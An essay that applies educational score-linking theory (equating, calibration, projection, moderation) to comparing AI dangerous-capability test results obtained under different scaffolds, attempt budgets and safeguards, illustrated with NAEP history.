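# Why differing elicitation and scaffolding undermine the linking of AI capability tests

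## Linking tests, and what an AI test score depends on

In educational measurement, linking means relating scores on one test to scores on another, usually to compare people who took different tests. *A Framework and History for Score Linking* (Holland, 2007) traces the practice to at least 1914, when psychologists argued over how to put two scales for grading handwriting into common units. The same problem now arises with AI systems. AI companies test their models for hazardous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, and each company largely decides for itself what to test and how.

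Suppose two developers test for that hazard. The first gives its model 40 simulated break-ins and ten attempts at each, using a program that supplies a command line and a file for notes. It reports success on 60 percent. The second writes 25 longer exercises, uses a plainer program and allows one attempt at each. Its model completes 36 percent. (These figures are made up.) A regulator reads both reports and wants to know which model is the more capable attacker.

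The 24-point gap may come from the models, but it may equally come from the exercises, since the second set could be harder, or from the ten attempts and the better program. Let f(m, c, t) be the score of model m under testing conditions c on tasks t. The regulator has f(m₁, c₁, t₁) and f(m₂, c₂, t₂), but needs f(m₁, c, t) and f(m₂, c, t), with the same conditions and tasks for both models. Linking theory developed around differences in t, while c was largely something a testing organisation could keep constant. As Holland notes, the psychologist Truman Kelley understood by 1923 that a score reflects both the examinee's ability and the test's difficulty. Much of the later work consists of techniques for separating the two.

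### The forms of linking

The standard example of a link is temperature conversion. The formula F = (9/5)C + 32 turns 35 degrees Celsius into 95 degrees Fahrenheit wherever it is used. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999), part of an American inquiry into whether school tests could share a scale, makes this comparison but warns that a link between two tests is only ever an estimate, even when their content and format match perfectly.

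The Council drew on two earlier works to define its linking terms. *Linking Results of Distinct Assessments* (Linn, 1993) distinguished five types of linking: equating, calibration, prediction (which the Council calls projection), statistical moderation and social moderation. *Linking Educational Assessments* (Mislevy, 1992) had already cautioned against believing that statistical methods can make all tests comparable.

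Equating is the strongest form. The Council reserves the word for forms of a single test that share a blueprint, have about the same difficulty and reliability, serve the same purposes and take place under the same standardized conditions. The SAT, an American college admissions test, is the everyday case. The College Board gives it in many forms, some of which turn out a little harder than others, and equating removes that accident from the scores. Linear equating does so by matching means (μ) and standard deviations (σ), so that a score x on form X becomes

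y = μ_Y + (σ_Y / σ_X)(x − μ_X)

on form Y. Equipercentile equating matches the whole distribution. In an example from the same committee's interim report, the National Academies' *Coming to Terms*, 75 percent of a population score 122 or less on one test and 257 or less on another, so 122 on the first becomes 257 on the second. The claim that equating licenses is interchangeability: an admissions officer can ignore which form an applicant sat.

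That claim depends on how similar the two tests are and how similar the conditions were in which people took them. The formulas alone can't justify it, because they would produce a conversion table even for a French test and a driving test. Linking also requires a way to tell whether low scores come from a hard test or a weak group of examinees, and the National Research Council describes three ways to do this. One group can take both tests. Two equivalent groups, typically the halves of a random split, can take one test each. Or two different groups can take different tests plus a shared third one, the anchor, which shows how much the groups differ.

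Calibration covers tests of the same ability that differ in length, difficulty or precision. A school might screen pupils with a short version of a long reading test and report the results on the long test's scale. The two kinds of score are then comparable, but the short test's scores still have a larger margin of error, and the Council warns that some users will ignore this. A much larger example is the Anchor Test Study, which Congress requested in the early 1970s. It put eight commercial reading tests on the scale of one of them, cost about a million dollars, and produced reasonably close links for vocabulary and comprehension. The study was obsolete by the time it came out because the tests had changed.

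Writers use the word "calibration" in different ways. Some mean linking tests for different school grades. Others mean fitting statistical models from item response theory, which give the chance of success from an examinee's ability and a task's difficulty. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025), a chapter in the newest edition of a standard handbook, avoids the word.

Projection is prediction by regression. Many American students take the PSAT, a preliminary test, and then the SAT a year or so later. A statistician can use the scores of students who took both to estimate what SAT score to expect after a given PSAT score. Holland writes the prediction as E(Y | X = x, P), the average score on Y among members of population P who scored x on X. The population matters because the prediction is likely to be useful for students like those whose scores produced the equation, and less accurate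 for students who are very different. Projection also works in only one direction. The Council reports a correlation of .81 between two commercial tests of eighth-grade mathematics. At that correlation, linear regression predicts that a pupil one standard deviation above the mean on the first test will score 0.81 standard deviations above the mean on the second. Predicting back from 0.81 gives 0.66 on the first test, whereas equating would give the original score. Projection provides a best guess at the score a person would have got, but it doesn't imply that the two tests measure the same thing.

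Statistical moderation links tests that have different blueprints and were taken by different groups. In an example Holland credits to Linn, each school in a district writes its own examination, and all pupils also sit one district-wide paper. Statisticians can use the common paper to put every school's marks on one scale. A 70 at one school then corresponds to whatever mark shows the same relative standing at another, though the two schools may not have examined the same thing. The link improves as the common paper relates more strongly to the local tests, and Holland thinks little more can be said in general.

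In social moderation, experts compare performances on different tests against shared descriptions of each level, instead of matching score distributions. Evans and Lyons (2017) studied something close to this in a New Hampshire pilot that used performance assessments to determine whether students were proficient. They first looked for a definition of comparability looser than strict interchangeability of scores. They then had 85 teachers judge 396 samples of student work, by consensus scoring and by rank ordering, and found both methods effective as evidence of comparability. Such a link supports the claim that these judges consider two pieces of work to meet the same described standard.

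A proposed American assessment system faced a problem similar to the regulator's, because it would have let teachers choose the tasks. CRESST, a research centre on educational testing, concluded that the statistical methods for equating standardized tests did not apply to that system and that another approach was needed. It pointed to moderation, a method used by examining boards in England.

### Which link is weakest

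Specialists agree that equating is the strongest kind of link but disagree about which is the weakest. The National Research Council calls moderation "the weakest form of linking", good only for very general comparisons. Holland, in a framework he developed with Neil Dorans, sorts links by purpose into predicting, scale aligning and equating. Projection is a kind of predicting. Calibration and statistical moderation are kinds of scale aligning, which puts two tests on a common scale. Holland does not include social moderation among the kinds of scale aligning he lists, all of which work from scores. Moses, who follows this framework, describes predictions and projections as the links with the least restrictive requirements.

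These rankings conflict less than they seem to, because the best available link depends partly on the tests and partly on who took them. Projection requires almost nothing of the tests, but it needs people who took both. Moderation can be used without such people, though it supports only vaguer conclusions.

The hazard tests in the example are more like the SAT and the ACT than like two forms of the SAT, because different organisations wrote them to different specifications for much the same use. Colleges convert between the SAT and the ACT with a concordance, a table that aligns the scales of similar tests not designed to be interchangeable. One such table, described by Holland, drew on more than 100,000 students who had taken both tests. But concordances vary with the group of students used to build them. Moses reports different results for men and women, largely because mathematics made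 up 25 percent of the ACT total being linked and 50 percent of the SAT total.

### What produces an AI system's score

When a student takes an examination, the student brings ability and the examination board supplies nearly everything else, including the instructions, the time limit, the rule about calculators and the marking scheme. An AI model needs even more supplied, because it is a large set of trained numbers that turns an input, such as a text, into an output. Someone has to build the arrangements around it before it can be tested.

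The prompt comes first. It is the text that states the task, and it often adds advice on how to approach it. For anything longer than a question and answer, the model also needs tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and a scaffold. A scaffold is the program around the model that gives it those tools, manages its context (the text the model can take in at one time) and controls when it stops. Some developers call it a harness. In a simulated break-in, the scaffold passes the task to the model, the model writes a command, and the scaffold runs the command on a test computer and returns the result. This loop repeats until the model submits an answer or the scaffold ends the run. In a long run, the record may outgrow the context. The scaffold then has to cut or summarise something, and a password the model found an hour earlier may be lost.

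Sampling is how a tester draws outputs from the model. Most models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a tester has to choose how much randomness to allow and how many answers to collect. The inference budget is the total number of tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) or attempts, or the total time or money, that the system may use on a task. How the number of attempts affects the score depends on the scoring rule. If a model has a 20 percent chance of solving a task on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. A developer who averages over attempts would expect to report 20 percent for this task, while one who counts any success in ten would expect to report about 89 percent.

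Safeguards matter particularly for hazard tests. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and may add separate filters that block them. If these safeguards are active during the test, a refusal usually counts as a failure, so the score reflects both the model's capability and its developer's restrictions. This makes the score a poor measure of capability, though it may be the right one for judging the product as ordinary users encounter it.

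Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's capabilities through prompts, tools, scaffolding, sampling or further training. It takes skill and money, and it has no obvious end point. A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks the capability or that the tester stopped eliciting too early.

The division of labour varies from test to test, but for a published test it usually runs roughly as follows.

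| Ingredient | Who usually settles it | Nearest counterpart in a school examination |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and correct answers | The test's author | The question paper |
| Model | The developer | The student |
| Prompt | The author words the task; the developer often adds instructions | Directions on the cover sheet |
| Tools | The developer, sometimes within limits from the author | Calculators and reference books |
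| Scaffold | The developer, unless the author supplies one and the developer uses it | No close counterpart |
| Sampling | The developer | No close counterpart |
| Inference budget | The developer, sometimes under a cap from the author | The time limit and the right to resit |
| Safeguards on or off | The developer | No close counterpart |
| Scoring rule | The author defines success; the developer often picks the number of attempts and how to combine them | The marking scheme |

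When a developer writes its own hazard test, as both do in the example, it settles every row.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what is being tested. If it is the model alone, the scaffold and the budget are measurement conditions, and a fair comparison has to hold them equal or correct for them. If it is the whole system, the scaffold is part of what the test measures, and the advantage from a stronger one needs no correction. A regulator could reasonably ask about the system to judge the risk from a product as sold, or about the model to judge the risk if someone steals it and fits it with a better scaffold.

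Equating requires common conditions by definition, so it cannot be used to compare models tested under different ones. Moses does not expect interchangeable scores even from links between the paper and computer versions of one human test, though he thinks studies of such links can at least inform the fairness of score reports. Calibration would require evidence that both sets of exercises draw on the same ability despite the different programs around the models. The regulator would need a fair number of models that had taken both tests for projection, and a spread of scores on each test for statistical moderation, but each developer in the example has tested only one model, its own. Expert judgement can nearly always produce a comparison, but it is unclear whether differing conditions make it the only option or whether enough is known about how scaffolds and budgets affect scores to support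 a stronger link.

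## The conditions linking requires, and how variable elicitation breaks them

Two developers who test under different conditions cannot equate their scores, but the requirements for equating still help in choosing among weaker kinds of link, because each weaker kind drops some of those requirements. Moses lists six requirements, building on five that Holland and Dorans compiled in 2006 from decades of earlier work. The two tests must measure the same construct, meaning the same underlying ability. Examinees must take them under the same conditions, which was not a separate requirement on the 2006 list. The scores must be equally and highly reliable. Examinees must have no reason to prefer one test to the other (equity). The conversion between scores must be the same whichever group of examinees supplied the data (invariance), and the conversion from the first test to the second must be the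 inverse of the conversion from the second to the first (symmetry).

No real pair of tests meets all six requirements perfectly. Moses calls them aspirational and mentions critics who found them vague, impractical or impossible. Testing organisations still get close by building and administering their forms the same way each time. Differing elicitation can make tests fall further short of every requirement except symmetry.

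### The formulas and the data they need

Let X and Y be two tests and T the population for which the link should hold. F(x) is the share of T that scores x or less on X, and G(y) is the share that scores y or less on Y. The equipercentile link is

e(x) = G⁻¹[F(x)]

Here G⁻¹ looks up the score on Y that has a given share of people at or below it. The linear link l(x), given earlier, matches only means and standard deviations. Regression, the usual method for projection, multiplies the slope of that formula by ρ, the correlation between the two tests:

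r(x) = μ_Y + ρ(σ_Y / σ_X)(x − μ_X)

When ρ is 1, regression and the linear link agree. As ρ falls, regression pulls its predictions towards the mean, whereas the linear link still matches the distributions. Moses reports a rule of thumb from Dorans that statisticians should build a concordance only for tests that correlate at .866 or more. At .866, a regression on X removes half the uncertainty about Y, as given by the expression 1 − √(1 − ρ²). For the two eighth-grade mathematics tests that correlated at .81, it would remove only 41 percent. Dorans also pointed out that these methods could align two columns of random numbers, and the resulting table would predict nothing.

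None of the linking formulas has a term for testing conditions. Their only inputs are two sets of scores, so anyone using them has to assume that the data collection design controlled for everything else that affects the scores. The choice of design therefore matters more than the choice of formula.

The single-group design, in which the same examinees take both tests, needs the fewest examinees and shows directly how well the tests correlate. With people, the first test may tire them or teach them something, so testers sometimes have half the group take the tests in the opposite order. This is less of a problem with AI models, because each fresh run starts from the same trained weights and the model retains nothing from the earlier test unless the tester passes something on. Access is more likely to be the obstacle, since one developer would have to run its model on another's hazard exercises,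 which the other may want to keep secret.

The equivalent-groups design, which randomly splits test-takers into two halves and gives each half a different test, needs larger samples for the same precision. There are enough pupils for this, but far too few advanced AI models.

That leaves the anchor design. Group P takes X and the anchor test A, while group Q takes Y and A. One way to use the data is to chain two conversions, from X to A in group P and then from A to Y in group Q:

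X-to-Y score = l_Q[l_P(x)]

The chain is sound if each conversion would also have held in the other group. Another method uses the anchor scores to estimate how each group would have done on the test it did not take. This assumes that examinees with equal anchor scores have the same distribution of scores on that test in both groups. Moses recommends an anchor that represents the tests in content and average difficulty, and gives the traditional minimum length as 20 items or 20 percent of the test.

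He also warns that if examinees try less hard on a separate anchor than on the test itself, the link will almost certainly be biased, so testing organisations disguise the anchor. A developer could unintentionally produce the same bias by spending weeks adapting its scaffold to its own exercises and then running the shared anchor exercises with default settings. Its model would look weaker on the anchor than on the developer's own test, and the analyst would conclude that the developer's test was easy.

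### What differing elicitation does to each requirement

The requirement of a common construct can fail even if developers use identical tasks. Suppose both developers in the hazard example want to measure skill at breaking into computer networks. One scaffold includes a program that scans a network for known weaknesses, so the model only has to read the results and choose a target. The other provides only a command line, so the model has to know how to find weaknesses itself. The same exercise then requires somewhat different abilities from the two systems, much as an arithmetic test measures a different skill when pupils have calculators. If a scaffold has no file for notes, a long exercise also tests how well the model works within a limited context. Active safeguards change the construct most, because refusals are scored as failures.

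When elicitation varies, the requirement of equal conditions fails by definition. Moses repeats the psychometrician Michael Kolen's list of conditions that a test maker controls: instructions, layout, timing, scoring procedures, aids, and whether the test is on paper or computer. Kolen adds conditions that the test maker can't directly control, such as the stakes, people's reasons for taking the test and how they prepared. Each AI developer typically chooses the counterparts of the first list, such as the prompt, tools and inference budget, for its own model alone. Elicitation effort is more like preparation, except that the developer preparing the model may also have written the test.

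Reliability is how consistent scores would be if the same examinees retook the test. The second developer in the example allowed one attempt at each of 25 exercises and reported 36 percent. If the exercises were all equally hard for its model, chance alone would give that figure a standard error of about 10 points. Averaging over ten independent attempts at each exercise would reduce the error to about 3 points. The National Research Council says that testers cannot equate test forms of different reliability and that errors should be of similar size at equivalent points on the two scales.

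Counting any success in ten attempts as a pass makes tests harder to link because it stretches the low end of the scale and compresses the high end. Two models that succeed on 2 and 5 percent of single attempts would score about 18 and 40 percent under this rule, while two that succeed on 20 and 50 percent would score about 89 and 99.9 percent. The test therefore separates weak models much better than strong ones. An analyst with the results for each task could reverse the calculation if the attempts were independent, but would learn very little about models near the top of the scale.

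In its strict form, equity requires that examinees of any given ability face the same distribution of converted scores on X as of scores on Y, so that they have no reason to care which test they get. The Council reports some lore among test specialists that a person who expects to do badly and is willing to gamble should choose the less reliable form, because it offers a better chance of an undeservedly high score. In hazard testing, the developer benefits from a low score, so if it expects its model to score slightly above a danger threshold, a noisier test gives it a better chance of landing below. A weaker scaffold would lower the score more dependably. This matters even if the developer is acting in good faith, since it has less reason to keep improving a scaffold once the result is reassuring.

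California once considered letting school districts choose from a list of linked commercial tests. Schools could earn money for high scores, and many people feared that districts would pick the test that best fitted their own curriculum. According to the Council, many experts also doubted that the tests could be linked satisfactorily, and the state eventually chose a single test for everyone.

Invariance fails when a conversion that is accurate for one group of examinees is inaccurate for another. The Council describes a link between North Carolina's school tests and a national survey of achievement that predicted statewide results with only modest error. However, the analysts had to adjust the link by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups, which made it unsuitable for predicting individual scores. With AI systems, the groups could be models from different developers,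 or models trained with and without a particular scaffold. This matters to a regulator assessing a single model, because a link that is right on average may be wrong for that model.

Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, introduced two measures of how far linking functions differ between groups. One of them, at a given score x, is

RMSD(x) = √{Σ w_g[e_g(x) − e(x)]²} / σ_Y

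where e_g is the conversion estimated from group g alone, e is the conversion from everyone together, and w_g is the group's share of the population. A value of 0 means that every group gives the same conversion. Nothing in the measure is specific to human examinees, but it needs enough models in each group to estimate a separate conversion.

Differing elicitation does not itself break symmetry, because the equipercentile and linear formulas are reversible whatever scaffolds produced the scores. This reversibility is a property of the algebra, not evidence that the link is good. An analyst loses symmetry only by using regression instead, which differing elicitation makes more likely because it tends to lower the correlation between tests.

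### Separating ability from the scaffold

The damage is easier to follow in a small statistical model. Let P be the chance that a system succeeds at a task. Then

logit P = θ(model) + δ(scaffold) + γ(model, scaffold) − b(task)

The logit of P is the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P), so a 50 percent chance has a logit of 0 and a 73 percent chance has a logit of about 1. The task's difficulty is b. "Scaffold" here means all the conditions, including the prompt, tools and budget.

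θ is the model's ability under scaffold 1, so δ and γ are both zero in that scaffold. For scaffold 2, δ is the average gain over scaffold 1 among a stated set of reference models. γ is the amount by which a particular model's gain departs from that average, the model-by-scaffold interaction.

Without δ and γ, the equation is the Rasch model, the simplest in item response theory, which has one number for each examinee and one for each task. Eckes (2009), in *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement*, describes models that add other influences on a score, such as the raters who mark an essay. Like a severe rater, a poor scaffold lowers the score of every examinee it is used with. Including a separate interaction term is also common, and *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) uses one for models tested in both Chinese and English.

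Suppose model A has an ability of 0.5 and takes test X, whose tasks all have difficulty 0, in scaffold 1. Model B has an ability of 0 and takes test Y, whose tasks all have difficulty 0.5, in scaffold 2. Scaffold 2 has δ = 1, and B gains the average amount from it, so γ = 0. The logit is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 for A and 0 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for B, so both models succeed on 62 percent of their tasks.

Suppose an analyst has already put the tasks on a common scale and knows that Y is harder by half a logit. If the analyst ignores the scaffold, B appears to have an ability of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, above A's 0.5. Subtracting δ gives B's true ability of 0, which is below A's.

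But perhaps B gains nothing from scaffold 2, because it never uses the extra tools. Then γ = −1, the logit is 0 + 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, and B succeeds on 38 percent of the tasks. The same correction now does harm:

| B's response to scaffold 2 | B's score on Y | Estimate ignoring the scaffold | Estimate after subtracting δ | True ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain (γ = 0) | 62% | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
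| No gain (γ = −1) | 38% | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |

From a score of 38 percent alone, an analyst can't tell whether B has ability 0 and got nothing from the scaffold or has ability −1 and got the usual benefit. The correction is right in one case and wrong by one logit in the other.

#### Anchoring the scaffold

Estimating δ requires a model tested in both scaffolds. Suppose model C succeeds on 50 percent of a set of tasks in scaffold 1 and on 73 percent of the same tasks in scaffold 2. C's ability and the tasks' difficulty are the same in both runs, so they cancel, and the difference of 1 logit is C's gain from using scaffold 2 instead of scaffold 1. If every model gains the same amount, the analyst can subtract 1 logit from any result from scaffold 2, including B's.

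Shared tasks alone can't separate a scaffold's contribution from a model's ability. If A and B each attempted a common set of tasks in their own developers' scaffolds, B would come out ahead by 0 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 logits, because the shared tasks would account for task difficulty but not for the scaffolds. In school testing, shared questions are usually enough because both groups take the test under the same conditions. When the conditions differ, the analyst needs shared tasks to estimate task difficulty, b, and shared models to estimate the scaffold's contribution, δ.

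Shared models still show only what those models gained. C's difference is δ plus γ for C, and averaging over many models gives δ but not γ for B. Suppose half the reference models gain 1 logit from scaffold 2 and the other half gain nothing. The average gain is 0.5 logits, and subtracting it leaves an error of half a logit for every model in the set. If abilities have a standard deviation of 1 logit, Dorans and Holland's measure would be 0.5 on this scale.

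Human equating has a similar limit. As Moses notes, it adjusts for fixed differences in difficulty between two forms, but not for interactions between particular test takers and particular items. For example, one pupil may happen to know the subject of a reading passage when another doesn't. Such effects partly average out over a long test. But γ is the same on every task in the equation, so a longer test doesn't reduce it and only gives the analyst a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

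The direct way to learn γ for B is to run B in scaffold 1 as well, but that run measures θ itself, so the correction is no longer needed. An analyst can skip the run only if interactions are small enough to ignore, or if a statistical model can predict B's interaction from other evidence. Moses describes a proposal in human testing that makes a different adjustment at each level of ability. That proposal may violate the requirements of invariance and consistent scoring, and a separate adjustment for each AI model would face the same objection.

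A scaffold may also help more with some tasks than with others, which the equation does not account for. A file for notes, for example, should matter more in a ten-hour exercise than in a ten-minute one. If the benefit does vary by task, a δ estimated on short exercises would be wrong for long ones even if all models responded alike to the scaffold. The reference models would therefore have to attempt tasks like those in the tests being linked.

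#### When each developer runs only its own model

Suppose now that nobody has run any model in both scaffolds. All that the analyst learns about B, after allowing for task difficulty, is

θ + δ + γ = 1.0

One equation has three unknowns, so different combinations fit it equally well. B's ability could be 0 with a scaffold that adds 1 logit, 1 with a scaffold that adds nothing, or 3 with a scaffold that subtracts 2. Adding tasks or attempts would make the estimate of 1.0 more precise but wouldn't show which combination is right. Testing more models from the same developer wouldn't help either, because it runs them all in scaffold 2. If γ is negligible, their results do show how those models compare with one another, because each result includes the same δ.

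This problem is well known to specialists in essay marking. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* describes marking schemes in which raters work in fixed pairs. Even if all the examinees answer the same questions, the ratings form disconnected subsets, because no examinee in one subset has been marked by a rater from another. Strong essays marked by severe raters then can't be distinguished from weak essays marked by lenient ones. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, part of the manual for a program that fits many-facet models, advises that only measures within the same subset are directly comparable. When subsets are disconnected, the program reports one of infinitely many solutions, "all equally likely".

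If the marking is already over, the only way to connect the separate groups of results is to add an assumption. An analyst could assume that the two scaffolds are equally good, which would put B at 1.0, or that the two models are equally able, which would put B at 0.5. In the example B is at 0, so both assumptions are wrong, and no data from either developer would reveal the error.

### Treating the whole system as the examinee

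One reply is that the scaffold isn't a testing condition, and that the examinee is perhaps the model and scaffold together. People use AI models through scaffolds, so a developer that builds a good one has made a better product. Similarly, nobody subtracts the effect of a good tutor from a student's SAT score, and Kolen lists preparation among the things a test maker does not control.

Treating the system as the examinee solves much of the problem, because its ability is then θ + δ + γ and the analyst no longer has to separate the terms. B's system has an ability of 1.0 and A's has 0.5, so it is true that B's system is more capable, given B's normal gain from scaffold 2. Shared tasks are enough to link the two tests, since task difficulty is the only nuisance left and each system has a fixed trait for the tests to measure.

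Some conditions remain outside the system, though, such as the number of attempts, the spending limit and the scoring rule. These still have to match because they affect a system's score just as they affect a model's. A developer could define them as part of the system too, but if every difference in conditions counts as part of the examinee, the requirement of equal conditions no longer excludes anything. The same model tested with ten attempts and with one would then count as two different examinees, and the regulator would be comparing the developers' choices along with their models.

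The larger problem is that a link between systems doesn't show how either model would perform in someone else's scaffold. If A also gains the average amount from scaffold 2, it would reach 1.5 there against B's 1.0, reversing their order. Someone who stole both models could make that switch, and so could a customer with access to A and a better scaffold than its developer's. Moses quotes a caution that comparability between different tests is "assured only for that specific group taking the tests under specific conditions". Here the group consists of complete systems, so a model in a new scaffold is an examinee from outside the group.

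Apart from sampling error, a system's score is a lower limit on what its model can do in the best available scaffold. If B's system scores 1.0, at least one scaffold gets 1.0 out of B. When a hazard test score is high, this lower limit may be all the regulator needs. Low scores are the reassuring results in hazard reports, but the regulator learns much less from them because a better scaffold might raise them.

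### Matching the link to the effect

No effect is exactly zero, so an analyst has to decide how large an interaction is tolerable. Testing organisations face the same decision when score conversions differ slightly. Moses describes a traditional criterion, the "difference that matters", which is usually half a reporting unit because smaller differences tend to vanish when scores are rounded. He cautions against applying it dogmatically, since two nearly equal scores can still round to different numbers. For hazard tests, a sensible unit would be the smallest difference in ability that would change a decision. In the example, A and B are half a logit apart, so interactions of that size could reverse their order.

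Dorans's minimum correlation of .866 gives another indication. Suppose the models take a test so long that chance error is negligible, and their interactions are unrelated to their abilities. The correlation between their results in the two scaffolds is then

ρ = 1 / √(1 + s²)

where s is the standard deviation of γ divided by the standard deviation of θ. The correlation falls below .866 once s exceeds about 0.58. By this criterion, an interaction a little over half as variable as ability itself is enough to rule out a concordance, even with identical tasks.

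Four cases then call for different links between models:

| Effect of the differing conditions | Strongest link between the models | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Equating, if the tests are forms of a single test; otherwise whatever link the tasks allow | Reference models that score the same under both sets of conditions |
| The same for every model | Calibration, after subtracting the effect | Tests of the same ability, and reference models run under both sets of conditions |
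| Different from model to model | Projection, for models similar to those studied | A group of models that took both tests, each test under its own conditions, and a margin of error that includes the interaction |
| Unknown | Social moderation | Experts who can examine what each system did and how its developer tested it |

A constant effect permits calibration but no stronger form of linking, because subtracting δ does not remove the difference in the tests' conditions or any difference in their reliability. Calibration may still be enough to rank two models. An effect counts as constant here if the same correction works for every model, so an effect of extra attempts that follows a known formula would also qualify.

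Projection can be used despite an interaction because it does not assume that the two tests measure the same thing. Regression treats the differences between models as prediction error, so a large γ widens the margin of error around each prediction. That margin is reliable only for models similar to those in the data, and a newly trained model may differ from them.

When the conditions are unknown, statistical moderation is also possible if all the systems have taken a common test. But matching their scores compares the systems as their developers ran them, and still doesn't separate θ, δ and γ. Experts can at least read the records of a run and see, for example, that a model failed because its scaffold lost a password, but only if the developer supplies those records. Their judgement about how the model would have done with a better scaffold is still an estimate.

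## Evidence from human tests given under different conditions

School testing programmes control conditions far more tightly than AI developers do, and small changes have still spoiled their comparisons. The best-known case comes from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), an American survey that tests national samples of pupils aged 9, 13 and 17. NAEP reports results for groups, not individuals, and is partly meant to show whether today's pupils read better or worse than earlier ones did.

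### The NAEP reading anomaly

In its early years, NAEP often played a tape recording that read questions aloud and set the pace, so everyone in a room had to work through the same booklet. Educational Testing Service (ETS), the contractor that took over in 1983, dropped the tape from its main survey. It sorted questions into blocks and combined the blocks into many different booklets, so the same question could come early in one booklet and late in another. *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (Haertel, 2016) reports that the estimated reading performance of 17-year-olds then fell too sharply between 1984 and 1986 to be credible. The estimate fell less for 9-year-olds and rose slightly for 13-year-olds.

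Rothman (1988) reported in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* that scores in subjects other than reading looked normal, and that test publishers and state officials had seen no similar decline. NAEP officials looked for faults in the sampling and statistics. They even considered whether the Challenger space shuttle explosion had upset pupils who took the test that day.

*The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, an ETS technical report by Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. Changes in procedure remained a possible cause, but the analysts could not estimate their effect from the existing data. Both pupils and procedures had changed since 1984, and the data showed only the combined effect.

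The Education Department appointed its own panel of 15 experts, chaired by Haertel. According to Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, the panel found that pupils had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 test and had answered more background questions. The gap between strong and weak readers had also widened, and the panel suspected that the changes had hurt weaker readers most. It also thought the 1984 results might have been unusually high, because stiffer graduation requirements could have driven some weak students to drop out. One member, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, dissented. She believed the decline was real and that the move away from phonics might have harmed weaker 9-year-olds, but Haertel replied that curricula do not change that fast.

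In 1988 NAEP gave both the 1984 and the 1986 tests to a sample of students. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) then re-analysed the large apparent fall in 1986 reading scores in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. They concluded that reading had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986, at all three ages, and had recovered by 1988, according to *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990). The most likely reason for the large apparent fall was that NAEP had asked the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986. The National Research Council attributes the fall to a number of very small effects, none big enough to produce it alone. The researchers did not claim to understand the results fully, and NAEP continued to leave them out of its trend reports.

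If the re-analysis is right, the new procedures raised the estimated performance of the 13-year-olds, who had appeared to improve but had declined slightly, and lowered that of the other two groups. No single correction would have fixed all three results. Similarly, a scaffold's effect depends on the model it is used with, though the procedural changes in the human tests may themselves have differed by age.

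How much the anomaly matters also depends on the size of the differences NAEP was trying to detect. NAEP's *Context Effects*, a page of its technical documentation, warns of unacceptably large errors when a programme measures small changes over time and alters the context or timing of the questions. A regulator could tolerate such errors when comparing two AI models that are far apart, but not when asking whether a new model is slightly more dangerous than the last.

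### Bridge studies and changes of mode

Testing programmes now deal with changes in procedure mainly through bridge studies, which run the old and new procedures at the same time on comparable samples. Any difference beyond chance is then due to the procedures. NAEP did this in 2004, when it stopped using tapes in its long-term trend survey, removed "I don't know" as an answer option, updated some reading passages and offered new accommodations for students with disabilities. NAEP gave the old version to about 14,000 students in each subject, and the new version to about 24,000 in reading and 22,000 in mathematics. Haertel reports that the results differed by just a few points, and NAEP kept its existing scales.

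This design relies on equivalent groups of students instead of shared questions. NAEP prefers it whenever suitable samples are available, because linking through shared questions assumes that a question measures exactly the same thing in both tests, even if the context or administration differs. NAEP treats its estimates of a question's difficulty as valid only for the booklet and conditions that produced them.

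The other solution is to keep everything constant, as NAEP has done for long periods with its trend survey while letting its main survey change. But a question's difficulty can change even when its wording stays the same. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* gives the example of a science question about acid rain that NAEP used four times between 1978 and 1988. The question became easier, presumably because acid rain was in the news rather than because pupils had become better at science.

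The National Research Council found in 1999 that moving tests from paper to computer had so far shown little effect on what they measure or how statisticians can link them. Replacing hands-on tasks with computer simulations, however, made a large difference. One plausible explanation is that reading a question on a screen is much like reading it on paper, whereas a pupil using a simulation never handles the equipment. If so, giving an AI model a new tool is more like the change to simulations, because it can change what the model itself has to do.

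A test's format may also change the score gap between groups. Kolen compared boys' and girls' science scores from NAEP's two 1996 surveys, using half the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles as his unit. At the median, 13-year-old boys led girls by 0.34 units in the trend survey, but eighth-grade boys led by only 0.13 in the main survey. He thinks the trend survey's heavier use of multiple-choice questions may partly explain the difference, though the surveys also differed in content and sampling.

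A good mode study can show how much a change of conditions moves the average result of a particular population. If the effect is small or steady, the programme can adjust for it and keep reporting on the same scale. That doesn't make individual scores interchangeable, because the average difference can be zero when as many pupils gain ten points as lose ten. Moses reached a similar conclusion about paper and computer versions of a test. The caveats should accompany the scale, since a later change of software, timing or population may require another study.

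### State tests and NAEP

American states have long wanted to report their own test results on NAEP's scale, which would let them compare their pupils with the rest of the country without extra testing. The tests differ in content, but also in stakes. A state may reward or punish schools according to its own test, while pupils and teachers have little reason to care about NAEP. The National Research Council summarises several attempts to build such links, along with one from the military:

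| Link | Design | How well it held |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina mathematics test to NAEP | 2,824 students in 99 schools took 78 state questions and two blocks of NAEP questions; projection | Modest error for statewide results; adjustments of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups |
| Tests in four states to NAEP, 1990 to 1992 | Equipercentile conversion from 1990 data, then applied to 1992 results | Differences of 0 to 0.15 standard deviations between the two years |
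| Mathematics tests in four states to NAEP, 1996 | Eight samples of 1,852 to 2,444 students who took both tests; projection | 95 percent interval of almost 2 standard deviations for linked scores; different links by minority status and school district |
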